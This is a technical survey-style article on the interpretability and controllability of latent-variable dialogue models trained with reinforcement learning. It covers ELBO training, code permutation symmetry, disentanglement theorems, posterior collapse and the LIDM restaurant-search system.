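# Interpretability and controllability of latent-variable dialogue models trained with reinforcement learning

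## What a latent action is, and what it would take to read or steer one

A latent-variable dialogue model composes each reply in two steps. It first picks a value for a hidden quantity, the latent variable, and then generates words that depend on that value. When reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts which value the system picks, researchers call the value a latent action. These systems have handled restaurant search, hotel booking and negotiation, and reinforcement learning on the hidden value has raised the share of tasks they complete. But nobody decides in advance what the values mean. *LAVA* (Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues, 2020) reported record success rates for such a system but still named the lack of interpretability and controllability as a major challenge for all systems of this kind.

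### From a request to a reply

Suppose a user types "I need a cheap hotel in the north." The context $c$ is all the information the system has when it responds, which here includes this sentence, the two constraints in it, and the database result, say four matching hotels. The policy, a part of the model, uses $c$ to compute a probability for each possible latent action $z$. If there were only three latent actions, it might give code 12 a probability of 0.6, code 46 a probability of 0.3, and code 81 a probability of 0.1. The model draws one of them, and the decoder, the part that produces words, generates the response $x$. If the model draws code 46, the response might be "Do you need free parking?"

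The same question could also have come from another code, so its total probability is a sum over all of them:

$$p(x|c) = \sum_z p(x|z,c)\,p(z|c)$$

If the decoder produces the parking question with probability 0.05 under code 46, 0.001 under code 12 and never under code 81, the sum is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0156. *Latent Intention Dialogue Models* (Wen, Miao and colleagues, 2017) describes a restaurant-search system built on this equation. Some later models, including the one in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019), replace $p(x|z,c)$ with $p(x|z)$, so the latent action has to carry all the information the reply needs.

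A discrete latent variable takes one value from a finite list of codes, and a codebook gives each code a learned vector for the decoder to use. Wen and colleagues tried lists of 50, 70 and 100 codes. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi combined ten variables with twenty codes each, giving $20^{10}$ (about ten trillion) combinations. A continuous latent variable is instead a point in a space, so the sum above becomes an integral. In the same study, it consisted of 200 numbers drawn from bell curves whose centres and widths the model computes from the context.

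Wen and colleagues favoured discrete codes partly because a continuous space is hard to interpret, but that advantage shrinks as the number of combinations grows. An analyst can read sample replies for each of 100 codes in an afternoon. Ten trillion combinations are too many to read this way, so the analyst has to rely on each of the ten variables meaning something on its own.

### Imitation first, reward second

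Training usually has two stages. The model first learns latent actions from recorded replies, then reinforcement learning improves how it chooses among them. *Taming Continuous Posteriors for Latent Variational Dialogue Policies* (2022) describes this as the common approach.

In the imitation stage the corpus supplies contexts and human replies but no codes, so training has to infer the codes. Adding up every possible $z$ is too costly once the combinations run to trillions. Researchers therefore maximise a quantity that never exceeds $\log p(x|c)$, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

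$$\log p(x|c) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,c)}[\log p(x|z,c)] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z|x,c)\,\|\,p(z|c)\,]$$

The new element is $q$, an inference network used only during training. It takes the context and the human reply as input and estimates which code corresponds to that reply. The first term on the right measures reconstruction, which is how probable the decoder makes the human reply when given a code drawn from $q$. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution from $q$ is from the policy's distribution, and it is zero when the two agree. This term matters because there is no human reply in live use, so the policy must choose suitable codes from the context alone.

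In the hotel example, suppose $q$ is certain that the parking question came from code 46. The reconstruction term is then ln 0.05, or −3.00, and the divergence is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. The ELBO is therefore −4.20, just under the true log-likelihood of ln 0.0156, or −4.16. Researchers often scale the divergence down so it does not dominate; Wen and colleagues multiplied it by 0.1. Neither term involves any human category of reply, which is one reason a code can end up without a fixed meaning.

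Next comes reinforcement learning. The system produces replies and receives rewards, for example one point if the dialogue accomplishes the user's task. The return from turn $t$ onward is $R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}r_k$, where $r_k$ is the reward at turn $k$, $T$ is the last turn and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that arrive late. Training changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return $J$. This direction is the policy gradient. In word-level reinforcement learning, every output word counts as an action:

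$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\sum_j R_{tj}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w_{tj}\,|\,w_{<tj},c_t)\Big]$$

Here $w_{tj}$ is the $j$-th word of turn $t$, $w_{<tj}$ stands for the words before it in the same reply, and $R_{tj}$ is the return from that word onward. With latent actions, the sum over words disappears:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_t|c_t)\Big]$$

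Both formulas make an action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it, but they differ in the number of actions. A dialogue with 8 system turns of 15 words each contains 120 word-level actions but only 8 latent ones. These figures are close to those for the real conversations in *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), where dialogues that span several domains average 15.39 turns, about half of them the system's, and system replies average 15.12 words.

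With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, 120 word choices allow $10^{360}$ sequences, whereas eight choices among 100 codes allow $10^{16}$. If the only reward arrives at the end of the dialogue, word-level training has to divide the credit among all 120 words, and the language tends to degrade. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi use the latent-action gradient to update only the part of the model that computes $p(z|c)$, so the decoder keeps the phrasing it learned from people.

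### How researchers score the dialogues

MultiWOZ, the usual benchmark, contains 10,438 typed conversations in which one crowd worker played a visitor to Cambridge and another played a clerk with access to a database of hotels, restaurants, trains and attractions. Most systems work on a delexicalised version of the text, in which placeholders replace names and values, as in "[hotel_name] is a [value_pricerange] hotel in the [value_area]."

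The inform rate is the share of dialogues in which, for every domain in the user's goal, the last hotel, train or restaurant the system offers meets the user's constraints. The success rate also requires the system to give every piece of information the user wanted, such as a phone number or postcode. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with the reply the human clerk wrote at the same point. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts human text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

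Wen and colleagues pointed out that corpus-based success favours systems that give as much information as possible in the early turns, because the user's side of a test dialogue normally comes straight from the corpus and does not react to what the system writes. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, re-evaluated 13 systems and found that the published scores were also not directly comparable, because research groups had prepared the text and written the scoring scripts differently. Only 17.52% of the human replies that contained placeholders came out identical under all the systems' preparation methods.

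A more basic limit is that all four measures evaluate only the words a model produces, so a model whose codes no one can interpret can score as high as one whose codes anyone could read.

### What hand-written labels offer

Before latent actions, designers defined a dialogue system's possible actions by hand, as dialogue acts. A dialogue act is a label for what an utterance does, such as "request area" or "offer booking", usually with details attached, as in inform(domain=hotel, price=expensive). A developer who finds such a label in a log knows what the system was about to do, and can write a rule that forces or forbids that act.

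However, Budzianowski and colleagues called labelling dialogue acts arguably the most challenging and time-consuming part of collecting dialogue data. In their early trials, over about 750 turns, many annotations were very poor and some of what the clerks did had no label. The team expanded the list from 8 acts to 13, then screened and corrected workers before letting them annotate real dialogues. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.704 to 0.884, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

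Even a good list of dialogue acts covers only what its designers foresaw, and one label per turn would not be enough, since almost 60% of MultiWOZ turns carry more than one act. Hudeček and Dušek (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Latent Dialogue Actions With Less Supervision*, give the example of a call centre that has plenty of transcripts and logged database queries but no staff to label them. Latent actions suit that call centre because a model can learn them from the transcripts. However, the learned actions have no names, so the log would show a number such as 46 instead of "request parking".

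### Reading a code and setting a code

A latent action is interpretable if a person who knows only which code the system picked can say what kind of reply will follow. In *Unsupervised Discrete Sentence Representation Learning for Interpretable Neural Dialog Generation*, Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi (2018) wrote that this requires the code to capture salient features of the reply and to mean the same thing in every context. If code 46 goes with questions about parking in one conversation and with farewells in another, a list of all the replies under code 46 will not help a person predict the next one.

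Controllability means that a person who sets the code by hand gets the intended kind of reply, in language that still fits the conversation. An operator could have this without interpretability, by trial and error, if they found a setting that works but that nobody can describe. Interpretability without controllability is more misleading, because a code can accurately label the replies it accompanies without influencing them.

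Work on large language models has found the same split between reading and steering. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, discuss a "predict/control discrepancy", in which the internal features that help predict a model's behaviour are not the ones that help steer it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) addresses this by scoring each feature separately for its relation to the input and its effect on the output. In two Gemma models, features with high input scores were mostly in the early layers and features with high output scores in the later ones. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that some concepts are present in a model's internal activity but have no effect when used for steering. In a Llama model, steering towards a continent raised the target's probability by 0.77, while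 steering with concepts related to odd and even numbers typically changed it by less than 0.01.

Evidence that people can read or steer a latent action therefore comes in three grades, in rising order of strength: grouping, prediction and intervention.

Grouping means that similar replies lie together in latent space. For discrete codes a common measure is homogeneity, which is 1 when every code contains replies of a single act and 0 when the codes give no information about the act:

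$$h = 1 - \frac{H(\text{act}\,|\,\text{code})}{H(\text{act})}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty about the act, with or without knowledge of the code. The score needs a baseline because many small groups can each contain mostly one act by chance. On one restaurant corpus, Hudeček and Dušek found that randomly assigned codes scored 0.20.

Prediction goes further because it requires an explicit mapping from codes to acts that works on new dialogues. Hudeček and Dušek trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the code, to name the act. A high score can still mislead. If the user has just requested a phone number, a code that records only the request is enough to predict that the reply will contain one. Lubis and colleagues suspected that earlier latent-action models stored the situation in this way rather than the system's action.

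Only intervention tests influence. Take $N$ contexts $c_1,\dots,c_N$, set the latent action to code $k$ in all of them whatever the policy would have picked, generate the replies, and count how many perform the intended act $a$:

$$S(k,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{act}(x_i)=a], \qquad x_i \sim p(x\,|\,z=k,\,c_i)$$

The bracket is 1 when the reply performs act $a$ and 0 otherwise. The result must exceed the rate at which $a$ occurs in the same contexts when the policy picks the code as usual.

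The grades can diverge widely, as in this invented case. In a hotel system's training dialogues, clerks mostly asked for a further preference when several hotels matched and mostly offered a booking when only one did. The policy has learned to pick code 46 when there are several matches and code 12 when there is one. The decoder also receives the number of matches, and it has learned to use that number and ignore the code.

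| Situation (100 turns each) | Asks for a preference | Offers a booking |
|---|---|---|
| Several matches, policy picks code 46 | 90 | 10 |
| One match, policy picks code 12 | 10 | 90 |
| One match, code 46 set by hand | 12 | 88 |

Homogeneity over the two policy-driven rows is 0.53, compared with near zero for randomly assigned codes, and a classifier given only the code predicts the right act in 180 of 200 turns. Yet $S$ for code 46 and the act "asks for a preference" is 0.12, against 0.10 without any intervention, even though an analyst would reasonably give the code that label. The contexts don't explain the low $S$, because asking about parking would still have been a sensible reply in those hundred turns. If the decoder had relied on the code, the last row would look like the first.

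Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi came close to an intervention test in 2018. They generated replies from codes that the policy supplied, ran their inference network on the replies, and counted how often it recovered the original code. This "attribute accuracy" shows whether the code and the reply agree. It would also be about 90% in the invented hotel system, because the policy supplies codes that already suit the context.

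A fair intervention test has to use contexts in which the intended act is possible, since no code should make a system offer a booking when no hotel matches. Bhalla and colleagues wrote 210 open-ended prompts for this reason. The test also has to check the quality of the replies. A code that always produced "Would you like to book?" would score a perfect 1 on $S$ but be useless to a customer. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a strong enough intervention is easy to interpret because it can force the same output every time, so it compares interventions of equal strength. Bhalla and colleagues measured both coherence and intervention success in four language models, and found that intervening on internal features often damaged the text and did worse than putting the request in the prompt.

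## Why training does not settle what a latent code means

Training adjusts the policy, the decoder and the inference network together, and a code's meaning depends on all three. If the decoder also receives the context, they can all use code 1 for one meaning in hotel conversations and another in restaurant conversations, and the training objective does not penalise this.

### Swapping the codes in one context

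Take a trained model with policy $p(z|c)$, decoder $p(x|z,c)$ and inference network $q(z|x,c)$. For each context $c$, choose a permutation $\sigma_c$, which is a rule that shuffles the numbers of the codes. Then build a second model:

$$p'(z|c)=p(\sigma_c(z)|c),\qquad p'(x|z,c)=p(x|\sigma_c(z),c),\qquad q'(z|x,c)=q(\sigma_c(z)|x,c)$$

The probability of a reply is a sum over all codes, and reordering a sum leaves the total unchanged:

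$$p'(x|c)=\sum_z p(x|\sigma_c(z),c)\,p(\sigma_c(z)|c)=\sum_z p(x|z,c)\,p(z|c)=p(x|c)$$

Both terms of the ELBO are also sums over codes, so they stay the same. The expected reward stays the same too, as long as the reward depends only on the words and later contexts contain the words but not the codes. Under those conditions, the two models produce every possible dialogue with the same probability.

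An example with two contexts and two codes shows the effect. In one context the user wants a cheap hotel room, and in the other an Italian dinner. In either context, the system could sensibly ask a question or confirm a booking. In the original model, code 1 produces a question and code 2 produces a confirmation in both contexts. The second model swaps the codes in the restaurant context only. The policy's probabilities are in brackets.

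| | Hotel context (both models) | Restaurant context, original | Restaurant context, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | asks a question (0.7) | asks a question (0.2) | confirms a booking (0.8) |
| Code 2 | confirms a booking (0.3) | confirms a booking (0.8) | asks a question (0.2) |

Suppose the decoder gives the reply "Your table is booked" a probability of 0.1 under the confirming code and zero under the asking code. The reply then has a total probability of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 in both models. If the inference network correctly assigns the reply to the confirming code, both models have an ELBO of ln 0.1 + ln 0.8 = −2.53. A reward of one point for confirming the table averages 0.8 in both.

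An analyst would notice the difference. If the two contexts are equally common, homogeneity falls from 1 in the original model to below 0.01 in the swapped model, where code 1 accompanies questions and confirmations about equally often. Setting code 1 by hand always produces a question in the original model, but in the swapped model it does so only in the hotel context.

With $K$ codes and $N$ contexts, there are $(K!)^N$ such models, and only $K!$ of them shuffle the codes the same way in every context. For two codes and ten contexts, that is 2 models out of 1,024.

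*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) gives the same example for a robot, in which code 1 means "left" in one state and "right" in another. Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi pointed out that when a dialogue model's decoder receives both $z$ and $c$, training encourages codes that people can interpret only together with the context. Wen and colleagues found that one code in their restaurant system, intent 0, led to very different replies in different dialogue states.

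Continuous latent actions have the same problem. *Olaf-World* (2026), a paper on video models, shows that different contexts can use different coordinate systems for the latent space without any change in the training objective. A latent action inferred in one context may therefore have a different effect in another. Many models pull their latent actions towards a standard normal distribution, which can rule out arbitrary rotations of the space. Discrete changes, such as reversing the sign of a coordinate, remain possible and can differ between contexts.

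### Why networks may still learn consistent codes

The swap shows that the objective does not require consistent codes, but a network may still learn them. The swapped and original models score the same, but training may reach one more easily than the other. A neural decoder uses the same weights in every context, and a small change in its input usually causes a small change in its output. To reverse the meaning of a code between two similar contexts, the decoder would have to change its output abruptly.

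Lachapelle turns this intuition into a theorem for models that learn actions from video. In these models the inference network receives two successive frames and outputs a code, and the decoder predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. Each code has the same meaning in every state if the following conditions hold:

- The real effect of each action, the decoder and the inference network all vary continuously with the state.
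- Different actions always have different effects.
- For each action, the states in which it occurs form one connected region.
- Training also pushes the inference network towards certainty about the code.

If the regions for any two actions also overlap, two actions never share a code.

It is unclear how far this carries over to conversation. Words do not vary continuously, so the argument could apply only to the vectors that a network computes from them. Hotel and restaurant conversations might also form separate regions. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) proves a related result that covers such regions, for data that record which of several people acted. Within a connected region, the only remaining uncertainty is how the codes are shuffled, which a few labelled actions can settle. The shuffle can differ between disconnected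 regions, so each region needs its own labels.

Context dependence also varies with the model's design. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026) measures it in video and control tasks and reduces it without using action labels. Its method recovered the true actions with 57–61% less error than an earlier method, LAOM, on a simulated hopper, cheetah and walker, and with 23% less error on a humanoid. These tasks have known true actions to compare against, whereas dialogue researchers would first have to decide which human categories the codes should match.

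### A decoder that receives only the code

The simplest way to prevent the swap is to hide the context from the decoder, as Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi did. Each code then leads to the same distribution of replies in every context. The codes can still be shuffled, but only in the same way across all contexts, which is harmless because it only renumbers them.

But two codes are no longer enough for the hotel and restaurant example. A decoder that receives only "ask a question" cannot tell whether to ask about parking or about a time for dinner. The model needs four codes, one for each pairing of topic and act. In general, the reply depends on the context only through the code, so the code must carry at least as much information about the context as the reply does:

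$$I(Z;C)\;\ge\;I(X;C)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. With two equally common topics, the topic takes up 1 bit of the code. Given the policy probabilities in the table, the choice between asking and confirming takes up 0.80 bits on average. With eight equally common topics and similar choices in each, the topic would take up 3 bits and the choice still about 0.8. An analyst would then learn much more from the code about the situation than about the decision. This gives some support to Lubis and colleagues' suspicion that earlier latent actions encoded the context.

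The swap can also occur within the code if a latent action combines several variables, as in the model of Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi. Suppose the first variable represents the topic and the second represents the act. The decoder receives both, so it can treat value 1 of the second variable as "ask" when the first indicates a hotel and as "confirm" when it indicates a restaurant. Each combination still has one meaning, but the second variable has no single meaning on its own. The policy can choose the two variables independently in any context, because the context already determines the topic.

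*Discrete Autoencoders for Sequence Models* (2018) found this kind of dependence in a model that compressed text into a sequence of learned symbols. After changing some symbols and decoding the result, the researchers concluded that a symbol's meaning could depend on the symbols before it. They then used a simpler encoder that computed each symbol from only the eight characters or word pieces at its position. The symbols became more independent of their neighbours, though one still seemed to mean "X threat", with X depending on the surrounding text.

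### The impossibility theorem and its conditions

Ideally, each latent variable would control one property of the reply, so that an operator could change the dialogue act without changing the topic. Researchers call such a representation disentangled. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled data alone.

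The theorem concerns a continuous latent vector with at least two coordinates that are statistically independent of each other. It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations $f$ with these two properties:

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0 \;\text{ for all } i,j \text{ and almost every } u, \qquad P(z\le u)=P(f(z)\le u) \;\text{ for all } u$$

The first property means that every new coordinate depends on every old one. The second means that the transformed vector has the same distribution as the original. A decoder can undo $f$ before generating data, so both versions of the model produce the same data with the same probability.

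Rotation is the simplest example. Suppose $z_1$ controls whether a reply is a question, $z_2$ controls how formal it is, and the two are independent with standard normal distributions. Then $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$ are also independent and standard normal, but changing either one alone alters both whether the reply is a question and how formal it is.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem holds even with infinite data, so more data would not help. It also notes that the theorem does not account for any special structure in real data. A particular network might also favour the disentangled solution. Locatello and colleagues call such preferences inductive biases, and conclude that both the model and the data need suitable ones.

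Locatello et al. trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six training methods. The choice of objective explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Adding the strength of its regularisation term raised this to 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. The ELBO and other scores that need no labels did not reliably identify the good models. If the same is true of dialogue, a team could train fifty versions of a system and have no reliable way to find the one with the most readable codes without labelling some replies.

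The theorem assumes that nothing observed influences the latent distribution. In dialogue the context does influence it, and Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, showed that this kind of influence can make the latent variables recoverable. They considered models of the form

$$p(x,z|u)=p(x|z)\,p(z|u)$$

where $u$ is an extra observed variable, such as a class label, a time index or earlier data. The main conditions are:

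- The latent coordinates are independent of each other once $u$ is known, and follow distributions from the exponential family, which includes bell curves.
- The decoder does not receive $u$, and apart from added noise it turns different latent vectors into different outputs.
- There are $nk+1$ values of $u$ that change the latent distributions in sufficiently different ways. Here $n$ is the number of latent coordinates and $k$ is the number of parameters that $u$ controls in each.

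A model that fits the data perfectly then recovers the true latent vector up to a linear mixture of (possibly transformed) coordinates. Under some further conditions, each recovered coordinate corresponds to a single true coordinate, although their order is unknown and each may be transformed by its own nonlinear function. The coordinates can remain mixed if they are normally distributed and $u$ shifts only their means. In simulations with five hidden sources, the recovered sources had a correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while a standard variational autoencoder (trained with the ELBO) and two variants did not recover them.

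A context-blind dialogue model has the same form, with $c$ in place of $u$. For a latent action of 200 numbers whose centres and widths both depend on the context, the third condition requires 401 suitably different contexts, and any dialogue corpus has far more than 401 contexts in total. However, the theorem covers continuous outputs, and words are discrete. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed the result for discrete data too, but withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments suggest that recovery may still be possible. The theorem also assumes that a true latent vector produced the data. If a clerk's replies depend mostly on topic and politeness, a perfect method would recover those factors, even if a developer wanted dialogue acts.

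### When the decoder does not need the code

The models so far all use their codes, but equally good models can blur the codes or leave them unused. Suppose that in one context clerks ask a question half the time and confirm a booking half the time, and that a model has two codes, each with probability 0.5. One code could always produce a question and the other a confirmation, or one could produce a question 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. Both models reproduce the clerks' behaviour, and Schur uses these same numbers to prove that data from a single policy cannot identify the latent actions. In a third model, both codes produce a question half the time, so the choice of code has no effect.

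The third model is an example of posterior collapse. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines it as the state in which the reply carries no information about the latent variable, so the inference network's estimate equals the prior for every reply. In a dialogue model, the policy's distribution serves as the prior.

Collapse can even have an advantage during training. The ELBO falls short of the true log-likelihood by exactly the error of the inference network:

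$$\log p(x|c)-\text{ELBO}=\mathrm{KL}[\,q(z|x,c)\,\|\,p(z|x,c)\,]$$

This error is zero in a collapsed model as soon as the inference network copies the policy. But when the codes are meaningful, the inference network must first learn which replies belong to which code, and the error penalizes the model until it does.

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) found in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* that nearly all straightforward training runs collapsed, because the decoder could model the text well by predicting each word from the words before it. To prevent this, they gradually increased the weight of the divergence term from zero and hid some of the previous words from the decoder. With these changes, the model reached a loss of 101 on newspaper text, compared with 100 for a plain language model, and the divergence term contributed only 2 of the 101. The latent variable became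 useful when the decoder received no previous words at all. The latent model then reached a loss of 125, compared with 135 for the plain one, and the divergence term contributed 15.

Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi explained part of the problem by splitting the divergence term. For a model without context, its average over the corpus is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}[q(z|x)\|p(z)] = I(Z;X)+\mathrm{KL}[q(z)\|p(z)]$$

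where $q(z)$ is the average of the inference network's estimates. The ELBO subtracts this whole quantity, so it penalises any information that the code carries about the reply. A code survives only if it improves reconstruction by more than it costs.

In dialogue, the decoder can also do without the code by relying on the context. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) calls this "bypassing", where the model learns to ignore the latent variable if the decoder has direct access to the source text. Lachapelle describes the extreme case, in which the person in the data always does the same thing in the same state. The context then predicts everything, so a code adds no information. A corpus of conversations with clerks who follow a strict script would come close to this.

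### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning trains the choice of code directly, but the reward usually depends only on the generated text, so it does not correct these problems. Wen and colleagues rewarded replies for improving task success and for overlapping with the human reply, and Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi rewarded task success. Neither reward contains a term for consistent codes, so the original and swapped models get the same reward. In a collapsed model, every code leads to the same replies, so changing how the policy chooses codes cannot increase the reward.

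Reinforcement learning also changes how often each code occurs in each context. If the decoder stays fixed, setting a code by hand in the same contexts gives the same results as before. But homogeneity and prediction scores can change, because they depend on which codes the policy picks. If reinforcement learning teaches the policy in the swapped model to always confirm the table and always ask the hotel question, the policy uses code 1 every time. Knowing the code then no longer helps predict the act.

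When latent actions are continuous, reinforcement learning can also move the policy outside the regions of latent space that the decoder was trained on during imitation. The policy gradient can push the centre of the policy's bell curve any distance in whatever direction has brought reward. If the training vectors mostly had a first coordinate between −2 and 2, and the policy now draws values around 5, nothing in training has determined what the decoder should produce there. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi suspected that this was why their Gaussian latents were unstable.

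A policy that uses discrete codes must choose from a fixed list, but it can combine the codes in new ways. The 8,438 training dialogues in MultiWOZ contain fewer than 70,000 system replies, so a decoder trained on them is exposed to only a tiny fraction of the ten trillion combinations possible in the model of Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi. Each separate code does at least appear in the decoder's training, whereas a distant point in a continuous space may resemble nothing in that training.

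### What can fix the meaning of a code

Labels are the most direct way to break the symmetry. In the restaurant context, a single label assigning "Your table is booked" to code 2 can separate the two models. The original inference network gives that code a probability of 1 and the swapped one gives it 0, so a training term for the label would rule out the swapped model. A label in the hotel context would not help, because both models agree there. A small set of labels is therefore more useful when spread across all topics than when concentrated on one.

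An auxiliary task can link contexts without labels. Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi trained an inference network that receives only the reply, so "Thank you, goodbye" gets the same code in every conversation. This does not fully rule out the swap, because "Your table is booked" reveals its topic and could still get a different code from "Your room is booked". Replies that occur in several topics keep the codes consistent across those topics, and delexicalised text contains more of these replies. Zhao and colleagues also used this network to penalise the decoder when a generated reply did not match its code. Lubis and colleagues chose a related task, in which the model infers a latent action from a reply alone and then reconstructs the reply from that action.

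Restricting the decoder's input also works, and the decoder can still keep some of the context. If it receives only the code and the topic, a code's meaning can change only between topics. A system with five topics would then have at most five lists of codes for people to label. The codes would no longer have to carry the topic, but they would still have to carry any other details the reply needs, such as whether the user has already chosen a day.

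## Numbered intentions for restaurant search (LIDM, 2017)

The Latent Intention Dialogue Model (LIDM) helps a user find a restaurant by picking one of up to 100 codes at each turn and writing a reply from it. Wen and colleagues called the codes intentions and presented them as interpretable. In *Recurrent Neural Network Language Generation for Dialogue Systems*, Wen (2018) explained that earlier neural dialogue systems were hard to debug because developers had no readable way to control a reply, and that a numbered list of codes could provide one.

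### From the user's words to a code

LIDM was trained on CamRest676, a corpus of 676 typed conversations about 99 restaurants in Cambridge. Wen, Vandyke and colleagues (2016) collected it from crowd workers in roughly three days for about $400, as they describe in *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System*. One worker played a user with a task, such as finding a Chinese restaurant in the north. Another played the clerk, entered the user's constraints in a form, looked at the matching restaurants and typed a reply. Users could specify food, price range and area, and could ask for details such as the address, phone number and postcode.

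The model represents the context as a state vector $s$ with three parts: an encoding of the user's latest sentence, the estimated constraints and requests so far, and a marker for how many restaurants match, from none to more than five. The estimates come from separate networks trained beforehand on the clerks' forms, so LIDM does need some human annotation, though no dialogue acts. A small network then gives each code a probability:

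$$\pi(z|s)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2^\top\tanh(W_1^\top s+b_1)+b_2\big)$$

The matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are learned, and the softmax turns one score per code into probabilities that add up to 1. The decoder writes the reply word by word from a control vector $d$, which depends on both the code and the state:

$$d = W_4^\top z\;\oplus\;\big[\mathrm{sigmoid}(W_3^\top z+b_3)\cdot W_5^\top s\big]$$

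Here $z$ is a vector with a 1 at the position of the chosen code and zeros elsewhere, and $\oplus$ joins two vectors end to end. The left part is the code's learned vector. The right part is a transformed copy of the state, with each number multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends only on the code. If a code sets a gate to 0.02, a value of 0.8 in the transformed state reaches the decoder as 0.016, which is too small to have much effect.

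Wen and colleagues added the gate so that the decoder could not rely on the state alone, but training does not require any gate to close. A code with open gates gives the decoder enough information to write a different kind of reply in each context, which makes relabelling possible.

### Automatic labels from content words

The gate alone did not make the decoder use the codes. Early in training, the inference network picks codes almost at random, so they give the decoder little useful information. The decoder then learns to ignore them, a form of posterior collapse that Wen and colleagues called "disconnection". Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Generation and Snapshot Learning in Neural Dialogue Systems*, had already found that in LIDM's predecessor, which had no codes, the language model competed with the information meant to guide it.

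The remedy was to label some replies automatically. Wen and colleagues removed function words from every reply, clustered the replies by the content words that remained, and assigned the largest clusters to the codes in order of size. This labelled about 35% of replies for the 50-code model and 43% for the 100-code model. They printed eight of the clusters:

| Code | Replies in cluster | Content words |
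|---|---|---|
| 0 | 138 | thank, goodbye |
| 1 | 91 | welcome, goodbye |
| 3 | 42 | phone, address, and placeholders for their values |
| 14 | 17 | address, and a placeholder for its value |
| 31 | 9 | located, area, and a placeholder for its value |
| 34 | 9 | area, would, like |
| 46 | 7 | food, serving, restaurant, and a placeholder for the food |
| 85 | 4 | help, anything, else |

For a reply $x$ with an automatic label $\hat z$, training maximises

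$$\log\big[p(x|\hat z,s)\;\pi(\hat z|s)\;q(\hat z|s,x)\big]$$

so the decoder learns to write that reply from the code, the policy learns to choose the code, and the inference network learns to recognise it. Unlabelled replies contribute the usual ELBO, with a weight of only 0.1.

These labels depend on the words of a reply and not on its context, so they work against relabelling. But more than half of the replies have no label, and training on the ELBO can place those under any code, including one that already has a cluster. The clusters also follow wording more closely than function. Codes 0 and 1 both start out as farewells, and if the list of function words includes "no", as many such lists do, "there are restaurants serving Thai food" and "there are no restaurants serving Thai food" would fall in the same cluster.

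Wen later took the need for this extra supervision as a sign that the inference method still had trouble converging. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues learned latent actions without such labels.

### Rewarding the choice of code

In the reinforcement stage, Wen and colleagues went through the training dialogues again and updated only $W_1$, $b_1$, $W_2$ and $b_2$, the parameters of the policy. The decoder stayed as it was. At each turn the model replaced the clerk's reply with its own and received an immediate reward:

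$$r = 0.5\cdot\text{sBLEU}+\begin{cases}\;\;\,1 & \text{if the new reply improves task success}\\ -1 & \text{if it reduces task success}\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here sBLEU is the BLEU score of the single reply. If the model asks nearly the same question as the clerk, with an sBLEU of 0.6 and no effect on success, it receives a reward of 0.3. A reply with an sBLEU of 0.1 that supplies a missing phone number receives 1.05. For turns with an automatic label, the model had to use the labelled code and then updated its policy in the same way. Training lasted three passes through the data.

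With 100 codes, the success rate rose from 63.2% to 84.6%, while BLEU barely changed, from 0.242 to 0.240. The predecessor's best version reached 81.8%, and the clerks' own replies scored 91.6%. The test set was a fifth of the corpus, about 135 dialogues, so LIDM succeeded in about four more dialogues than its predecessor.

The gain from reinforcement learning is much larger than that, but it varied when Wen repeated the experiment for the thesis. Wen trained each model under 60 combinations of learning rate, regularisation and random seed, and reported the combination that did best on validation data.

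| Number of codes | Success in 2017, before → after RL | Success in 2018, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.9% → 82.4% | 78.7% → 77.2% |
| 70 | 61.0% → 81.6% | 80.9% → 83.8% |
| 100 | 63.2% → 84.6% | 69.1% → 81.6% |

The models score about the same in both years after reinforcement learning. Most of the difference is in their scores before it, which suggests that in 2017 reinforcement learning was partly making up for weak imitation training. Wen warned in *NNDial*, the public code release, that software revisions had changed some numbers and that even a different linear-algebra library could change them.

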